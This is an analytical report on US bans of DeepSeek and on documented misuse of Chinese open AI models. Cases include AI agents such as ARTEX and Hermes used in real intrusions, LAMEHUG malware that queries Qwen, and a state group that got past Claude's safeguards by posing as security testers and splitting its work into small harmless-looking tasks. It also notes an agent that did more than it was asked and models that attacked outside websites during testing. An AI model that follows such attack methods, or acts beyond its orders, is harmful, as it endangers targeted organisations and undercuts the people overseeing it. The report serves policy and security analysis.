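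Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the DeepSeek order on 24 July 2026. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released it on 19 October and published it in the Federal Register the next day. News reports give other dates. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. The Tribune, relaying the Epoch Times, dates the directives to 16 October, which is the day the government's contracting database began to list DeepSeek as excluded. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which follows the published notice closely, and the law firms advising contractors give 24 July as the original release date.

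The order requires agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through approved product lists and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

The second part matters most to other companies. A firm that sells an agency a document search tool may have built it on DeepSeek's model without putting DeepSeek's name on it. According to The Legal 500, contractors with the relevant clauses in their contracts must now make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied such products to the government or used them in carrying out the contract. They must report any they find within three business days.

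Agencies can ask CISA, which decides each request, for an exception, a waiver of particular requirements or more time. They must describe the product, explain why they need it (for example, because a critical task depends on it) and propose other ways to reduce the risk. ExecutiveGov reports that requests were due within 60 days of the order's issue, by 22 September, almost four weeks before the public could read the order. CyberScoop instead describes the limit as 60 days' advance notice. If ExecutiveGov is right, a contractor who discovered in October that its product was covered was too late to ask its customer to request an exception by the deadline.

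The civilian order exempts national security systems and systems for the most sensitive intelligence, which fall under parallel orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the civilian order is broader because it covers products developed using DeepSeek. A civilian agency such as the Department of Agriculture therefore has to remove some software that the intelligence agencies' order doesn't mention, though Congress had separately limited DeepSeek on intelligence systems.

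Private individuals and companies can still use DeepSeek despite the DHS order to remove it from federal agencies' systems. Under the regulation behind such orders, in the eCFR, they apply outside government only to federal contractors and subcontractors. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* also notes that the order does not cover personal computers.

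Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told Reuters that China opposes stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology, TechRadar reported. She said China would protect its companies' rights. Mullin must review the order within a year and every year after that. All three American orders were in place when Crowell & Moring published its advice on 5 November 2026.

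### Which claims the bans rest on

Nearly every restriction in the table is based on the fifth claim, that DeepSeek sends data to China. For example, IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) lists Mullin's reasons as DeepSeek's Chinese servers, the access Chinese law gives the state, the personal details users supply when they open an account, possible device tracking, and the sensitive information officials might type. DHS argued that such data, alone or combined with public information, could yield "actionable intelligence" about Americans or government programmes. CyberScoop points out that some of these privacy concerns would apply equally to American chatbots.

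Of Mullin's widely quoted reasons, only the malware warning concerns the model itself, and it relied on research into the iPhone app. If that research was NowSecure's, it covered a version of the app that was almost 18 months old when he signed.

Some bans also rest on the claim that R1 spreads propaganda. New York cited censorship, although banning the app on state devices does little about censorship, since staff can use it at home. DHS may have raised the same concern. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the department warned of "inaccurate, biased, or harmful content", but other accounts of the order don't mention this.

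Jailbreaks played only a minor part in the bans. Virginia's governor cited studies that had found security flaws in DeepSeek. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* lists unencrypted data and vulnerability to jailbreaking among them. The other governments in the table did not give jailbreaks as a main reason.

None of the restrictions is based on the model's answers about weapons, though those answers did feature in the political debate. Senator Young's office's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on Deepseek Opensource model* (2025), sent on 1 August, describes how a Wall Street Journal reporter got R1 to give instructions for a bioweapon attack and to write material encouraging teenage girls to harm themselves. Banning the app from official laptops protects government data, but it would not keep the app from someone planning an attack, because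 the bans cover civil servants and the fear was about other users.

The omission of agent hijacking is more surprising because hijacking would directly endanger an agency that used DeepSeek. CAISI had already found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than the leading American ones. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), from a news site run by AI models, claims that the order cites neither of NIST's two evaluations of DeepSeek. The passages that law firms and reporters quote don't mention them either. DHS therefore seems to have relied on old research into a phone app even though another part of the government had measured the risk in the models.

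### Whether to ban copies that run locally

Banning the hosted service from government devices is easy to justify because the data goes to a company that Chinese authorities can compel, DeepSeek has already left chats exposed on the internet, and agencies have many other chatbots to choose from. But if an agency ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, DeepSeek would receive no data, and most of Mullin's reasons would not apply.

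Early American measures focused on the service. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* reproduces a Senate bill that covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, or a company it owns. Microsoft made a similar distinction. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company did not let employees use DeepSeek's app. At the time, Microsoft was selling customers access to R1 on its own servers.

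The 2026 order goes further, though how far is unclear. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the order never uses the word "weights" or defines "implementations". On an ordinary reading, it covers products with DeepSeek's model inside them, even those that never contact China.

There are good arguments for that reading. A local copy keeps the model's faults, including its weak resistance to hijacking and the insecure code that CrowdStrike found. AppSOC, another security company, advised businesses in February 2025 not to use R1 for anything involving sensitive data. Its objections were to the model's behavior, including how readily it produced malware, so hosting R1 privately would not resolve them. Nobody can rule out a planted backdoor in the weights. A broad rule is also easier to enforce, because an agency buying software often can't see whether the supplier runs the model itself or sends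 each question to DeepSeek's API. FedScoop reported that the Transportation Department struggled at first even to block all of DeepSeek's web addresses. Since other capable models are available, the government gives up little by excluding one company's.

The first objection to the order is that the phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could cover many products. It might include the distilled models that began as Llama and Qwen, as well as Perplexity's decensored R1. Read literally, the order would require an agency to remove Perplexity's model from an offline computer but let it keep a Qwen model released by Alibaba, which the order does not name. A rule aimed at Chinese control of AI would ban the Qwen model and allow Perplexity's. The wording might even cover ordinary software whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code, and a contractor has three business days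 to report what it finds.

The ban could also make it harder for the government to study the model. FedScoop noted in 2025 that the need for research exceptions complicated proposals for a legal ban. CAISI, which is part of the civilian Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's models by running the weights itself. Read literally, the order would require CAISI to obtain an exception before continuing that work on its own systems.

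A rule based on risks instead of suppliers would avoid some of these problems. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, introduced one in October 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that it bars contractors from selling government data to third parties or using it to train language models or target advertising, whichever company made the model. A similar rule could require any agent that handles government email to pass a hijacking test. DeepSeek's 2025 models would probably have failed, and some American open models might have too. But such tests would not find a well-hidden backdoor, so excluding the supplier is safer for an agency that considers a backdoor in a Chinese model a serious possibility.

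## Misuse documented since the release

Banning DeepSeek from office laptops protects officials' chats, but it doesn't stop the hackers, fraudsters and poisoners described in the early warnings. Investigators have since documented criminals and state-linked hackers using DeepSeek's models against real companies and ministries. The well-supported cases all involve hacking, most date from 2026, and where the version is known, it is a successor to R1. The only case in which R1 is named rests on an unconfirmed claim by a person linked to Chinese law enforcement.

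### What a misuse claim has to show

A case counts as serious misuse of a Chinese open model only if it meets four conditions. A person with a bad purpose acted, rather than a researcher showing what such a person could do. Someone identified the model, for example from logs or configuration files. The model contributed something that mattered to the act, and harm followed.

Many widely repeated stories fail one of these tests. The journalist who got R1 to describe a bioweapon attack was testing the model and had no victim in mind. Hackers often work through agent programs that can connect to many companies' models, so the name of the program doesn't identify the model. The model's contribution is the hardest part to judge, because it depends on what the attacker would have managed without it. A burglar could use DeepSeek to translate a street sign, for example, but that would add very little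 to the crime.

### Criminals and lone hackers

The first big case concerned FortiGate firewalls, which companies use to guard their networks. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon Web Services, describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group out for money, who got into more than 600 of these devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The devices' owners had left the login pages open to the internet behind weak passwords, so the attacker didn't need a flaw in the devices themselves. From there the attacker entered internal networks, copied complete databases of login details from several organisations and went after their backups, as criminals often do before a ransomware attack.

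Amazon found that the attacker relied on at least two commercial language models but didn't name them. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Russian-speaking threat actor uses AI toolkits to breach 600+ Fortinet firewalls*, two research teams linked the tools to DeepSeek and Claude. DeepSeek reportedly produced scripts for scouting networks and extracting settings, and Claude scripts for assessing weaknesses. CyberInsider reports that the security company Hunt.io found the attacker had a program that sent results from live intrusions to both models and got attack plans back. DeepSeek's part in the break-ins is well supported because several teams named the same two models.

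The models seem to have helped the attacker break into many more badly protected organisations. AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium and thought that the same volume of tools would normally have required a development team. The models gave little help against better-protected organisations. The attacker's notes recorded repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed updates and closed unused ports. When a model's plan didn't fit what the attacker found, the attacker couldn't adapt it and moved on to an easier victim.

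In October 2026 CrowdStrike described break-ins at South Korean financial firms. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker stole data with the help of ARTEX, a program that turns language models into a team of hacking agents. The hacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, along with GLM-5.3, xAI's Grok 4.6 and Claude. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, CrowdStrike thought the hacker was probably an individual in China, and it had not confirmed any link to the state.

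The most detailed account of what a DeepSeek model did in such an operation comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In July 2026 it described a Chinese-speaking hacker in Zhuhai, China, who had connected DeepSeek, through DeepSeek's own API, to an open-source agent program called Hermes and gave it orders by text message. The investigators recovered the record of one session from May and found no instructions from the hacker after the opening task. The agent picked a publicly known software flaw, looked for systems that had it, failed to break in and concluded that the flaw wasn't worth pursuing. It then searched for a better one and chose a program running on 25,209 systems in China. It took a sample of about 100, contacted roughly 40 and found three with a vulnerable version. It failed to break into those too, because the pages it needed required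 a login.

The hacker did better without it, using ordinary tools by hand to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems.

Unit 42 claims that DeepSeek did hundreds of hours of analysis in minutes. That seems like an overestimate, since a short script could check the software version on 40 machines. The agent did do something new when it abandoned one approach and chose another without help. While carrying out an order, it also exposed the operation by opening the hacker's working folder to the internet, where investigators read the access keys, target lists and logs.

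### State hackers

Reports that malware had used Alibaba's Qwen also hold up. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware, which it named LAMEHUG, in phishing emails (messages that trick people into opening harmful files or giving up passwords) sent to Ukrainian officials. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, describes it as the first known malware to build a language model into its attack, and attributes it to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. CPO Magazine's *Russian Malware Found Using LLM To Issue Real-Time Commands* identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which the malware reached through Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts open models. Once installed, the malware used Qwen to generate commands for scouting the computer and stealing data.

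A competent programmer could have written such commands in advance. Using Qwen let the attackers change what the malware did without sending new software to the victim, but it also made them dependent on an American company that could cut them off. According to The Hacker News (2025), the security company Cato Networks found that the attackers had used about 270 Hugging Face access tokens, presumably so that they had spares. There seems to be no public figure for what the malware stole.

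The largest case linked to China came in October 2026, when CrowdStrike reported that a group it calls VAPOR PANDA had used ARTEX, mainly with DeepSeek, against more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists foreign ministries on several continents among the targets, along with American semiconductor and defence companies and telephone operators. The activity ran for 11 days and reached at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike reported extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries and the compromise of a Middle Eastern interior ministry. No government or victim had publicly confirmed this in the accounts that Bot Mutiny compared.

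CrowdStrike confirmed further activity by the attackers inside nine organisations, less than 5% of those they targeted, iTnews reports. The true number may be higher, since an intrusion that left no trace wouldn't be counted. A person stayed in charge and gave orders in Mandarin. ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion, much of it probably the same material reread at every step. CrowdStrike also found signs of a second commercial model that it couldn't identify.

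Google's researchers were less impressed by the campaign. One of them, Rohit Nambiar, called it a warning shot from unsophisticated "skids" (people who run other people's hacking tools) and said there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human involved. His description doesn't fit easily with the compromise of foreign ministries, though the ministries may have been easy targets.

Deepwatch, a security company, describes a campaign against government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, and attributes it with high confidence to suspected Chinese state operators. The operators used DeepSeek V4 Pro for the reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to run commands. Users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so its use doesn't prove that a Claude model was involved.

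It is less certain which AI model hackers used in other state-linked cases. The Record reports that hackers used Hermes to spy on Thailand's finance ministry. The hacker in Zhuhai ran Hermes on DeepSeek, but Hermes can run on other models. The Thai case may also be part of the campaign that Deepwatch describes, so the two may not be separate cases. Microsoft found ARTEX in attacks by another China-aligned group, Storm-0940, which in several cases went from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in under three hours. ARTEX also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so its use alone doesn't show that the group used DeepSeek.

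The broadest claim of misuse has the weakest support. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine tasks to AI and using it to develop malware. The figure comes from TeamT5, which tracks hacking in the Asia-Pacific region. The timing doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the groups may also have hired people or received new orders. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) nevertheless includes a summary, labelled as AI-generated, that presents the link as causal, with hackers doubling their attacks "by integrating" DeepSeek.

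### Propaganda and harassment

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user whom the company linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and who became prime minister soon after the request. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT.

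The user's reports also mentioned AI models that the teams ran on their own computers. One claimed that teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. If true, it is the clearest example of the private use that people feared from open weights, but there is no evidence of what R1 wrote or whether any of it reached the public.

The results OpenAI could see were poor. The campaign's YouTube videos had at most four views each, and the most viewed cartoon on one Japanese art site had 108. According to the user's own reports, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments. The harassment of individual dissidents, including forged documents and a fake obituary, was more serious, and some dissidents reportedly became less active or gave up. At least one of those efforts, the fake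 obituary of 2023, predates R1. About 300 people in one province did the work, and a better model might have saved them some time writing.

### Fraud, military use and weapons

Fraud committed with a Chinese model is hard to trace because writing a polite email in good Korean doesn't require a jailbreak. An OpenAI report describes users in China who sought to use open-weight models to write phishing emails, but OpenAI didn't show that anyone fell for one. The report also describes accounts that used ChatGPT to draft emails with flattering offers from a fake consulting firm, aimed at people with experience in American government. OpenAI couldn't tell whether they had sent the emails.

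Military use of R1 is not clearly misuse. The licence lets anyone use the model, including an army, and a Chinese officer who runs it to summarise documents is misusing it only from the viewpoint of China's rivals. The main public allegation of military use came in 2025 from an American official, who published no evidence.

The suspected misuse for biological and chemical weapons that a company has disclosed involved Claude. Anthropic found that R1 readily answered dangerous questions, but that was in a test and involved no malicious user, attempt to cause harm or victim.

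The limited documentation of misuse in these areas is weak evidence of safety. Companies that investigate network intrusions did much of the work of documenting the hacking cases, and they would have little reason to notice a fraudster's emails, an army's software or a laboratory in a garage.

### Capability shown in laboratories

Tests on simulated networks give a better idea of what newer models could do if misused. The research company Irregular ran Z.ai's GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and refused none. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests weren't identical.

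Anthropic reported in September 2026 that GLM-5.3 developed working attacks on software flaws in 12% of its attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, a model Anthropic restricts because it fears misuse. If that comparison is sound, anyone can download a model nearly as capable as Mythos, at least on this task.

The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes a test by the company Vals on two imitation corporate networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, and OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 in tokens, while one with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol cost $17 to $46.

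| Evidence | Actor or tester | Model | What the model did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven use | Russian-speaking criminal, FortiGate break-ins, January–February 2026 | DeepSeek and Claude | Produced scripts and attack plans | Over 600 devices breached |
| Proven use | Individual in China, South Korean financial firms, reported October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and others | Powered hacking agents | Data stolen |
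| Proven use | VAPOR PANDA, October 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek | Powered agents under human direction | Further activity confirmed inside nine organisations |
| Proven use | Suspected Chinese state operators in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Reasoned for an agent | Attacks on live systems, damage unclear |
| Proven use | Russia's APT28, LAMEHUG malware, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Supplied commands to malware | Ukrainian officials targeted, losses unclear |
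| Proven use, failed | Hacker in Zhuhai, May 2026 | DeepSeek | Chose targets and tried attacks | No break-in by the agent |
| Unconfirmed claim | Chinese law enforcement teams, 2025 | R1 and Qwen2.5 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Laboratory only | Irregular | GLM-5.3 | Completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks | No victims |
| Laboratory only | Vals | DeepSeek | Completed 73% of simulated tasks | No victims |

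### Misuse of closed American models

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude for an espionage campaign. CryptoSlate's *How Anthropic stopped AI agents working for Chinese state-sponsored spy campaign* reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, manufacturers and government agencies. Claude scouted networks, wrote attack code and collected login details with little human supervision. Anthropic said the group broke into a small number of the organizations. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and splitting it into tasks that each looked harmless.

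These hackers could have used DeepSeek. R1 and V3.1 were free to download, and a common jailbreak got past R1-0528's refusals in nearly all of CAISI's tests. They chose Claude even though they had to deceive it, most likely because it was better at the job. By October 2026, VAPOR PANDA was doing comparable work mainly with DeepSeek. This fits UK AISI's finding that the open models' lag in cyber skills had shrunk to four to seven months.

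Closed models have also been used for propaganda, and some of it spread further than the campaign against Takaichi. OpenAI banned an account, probably in Russia, that used ChatGPT to write articles about African politics under the name of an academic who doesn't seem to exist. News websites in several African countries published some of them. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6 that measures how far influence operations spread. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to invent Chinese immigrants and residents of the United States who criticised the country, and to write code for managing many social media accounts at once.

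Safeguards on closed models did not keep determined people out, but they did slow some down and expose them. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its models had refused the Zhuhai hacker's requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was the hacker's before Unit 42 got in touch. In the FortiGate case, the attacker gave one of the commercial AI services a complete map of a victim's network, including working passwords, so a provider that checked its logs could have warned that victim.

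Yet the Zhuhai hacker still had DeepSeek, and the campaign against Takaichi went ahead without ChatGPT. Unit 42 thinks it likely that the hacker settled on DeepSeek because it was the most permissive model on offer. How much one company's safeguards achieve therefore depends on the alternatives. Suppose they turn away a share b of malicious users, a share s of those switch to another model, and that model is r times as useful to them. The share of harm averted is then roughly

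b(1 − sr).

If a company turns away 90% of the people trying to misuse its model and all of those switch to a model half as useful, its safeguards avert 45% of the harm. If the other model is 90% as useful, they avert 9%. This calculation leaves out the value of catching people and warning victims, which doesn't shrink as other models improve.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their recent models, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. China's commerce ministry has drafted an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Weakening a model's abilities before release should last better than training it to refuse, because anyone who downloads the model would have to teach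 it the missing skills, not just remove its refusals. This doesn't affect the copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 that people already have.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also attacked outside websites during the companies' own testing in 2026. These were accidents that involved no malicious users, so they provide little evidence about whether safeguards stop misuse.

### Why the record undercounts

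OpenAI and Anthropic look for misuse in their records of ChatGPT and Claude use, and they publish some of what they find. DeepSeek has similar records for its app and API but doesn't appear to publish such reports. The Zhuhai hacker used DeepSeek's API, so the company could have noticed the attacks, but the public learned of them from an American security company. When someone runs a private copy of the model, there is no such record to check.

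Investigators therefore depend on attackers' mistakes. The FortiGate attacker kept plans and stolen data on a server that anyone could open. The hacker in Zhuhai lost everything because an agent did more than it was asked to do. VAPOR PANDA's control server intermittently exposed its files, and the people who broke into Thailand's finance ministry left hundreds of files in public view. Hackers who secured their servers, who are probably more capable, would be missing from this list. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

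A lack of documented cases can be weak evidence that no misuse occurred. If each misuse of a private copy had a 5% chance of coming to light, there would be about a 5% chance that the public had heard of none of 58 separate cases (0.95^58 ≈ 0.05).

Even a company with complete logs can't always recognise misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that much of the suspicious activity the company sees is ambiguous, since translating a text or building a website may be innocent or part of a crime.

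The companies that publish these reports also have commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against the attacks they describe. They have reason to publicise cases that involve Chinese AI and to make the AI's part sound large, as with Unit 42's hundreds of hours. This pushes the record in the opposite direction, towards overstating what the models contributed. It is one reason to give more weight to cases where several teams examined the same evidence, such as FortiGate, than to a single company's account.

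Because of these gaps, nobody can say whether open or closed models are misused more. Which cases get published depends on who was looking for misuse, and there is no count of the people who use each model for hacking without being caught.

### What a missing catastrophe can prove

Undercounting matters less for the most feared kinds of misuse, because people would notice an epidemic or a poisoned city even if they never learned which model had helped cause it. In the nearly two years since R1's release, nobody appears to have publicly linked such an event to any Chinese model.

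The more likely a catastrophe was according to a warning, the more two years without one count against that warning. If a warning implied a yearly chance h, the chance of two years without a catastrophe is (1 − h)². That is 25% for someone who thought R1's release brought a 50% yearly chance, and 98% for someone who put the chance at 1%. A person who found the two views equally plausible in January 2025 should now favour the second by about four to one. But two years without a catastrophe are about as likely at a 1% yearly risk as at no risk, and a 1% yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack would still be alarming.

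A year without an attack using R1 is therefore evidence against the claim that R1 itself, in the hands of anyone who downloaded it, would soon lead to mass death. It is much weaker evidence against Amodei's warning, because he placed the danger in later models and predicted no such attack with R1.

He did, however, say the danger might arrive later in 2025 or in 2026, and 2026 is nearly over. Open models now far outscore human experts on tests of virology knowledge, but no known attack has followed. He did say "might", but his forecast should still lose some credit if 2026 ends without any sign of the danger, and a warning deserves less attention each time its date is postponed.

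Ding and Anderson report that the latest warning came in November 2026 from Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent and a former OpenAI employee. He said that the cyber ability of models "and soon the bio ability" would reach a threshold where it was possible to do harm. The FortiGate and VAPOR PANDA cases suggest that models had already reached that threshold in hacking. Yao gave no date for biology.
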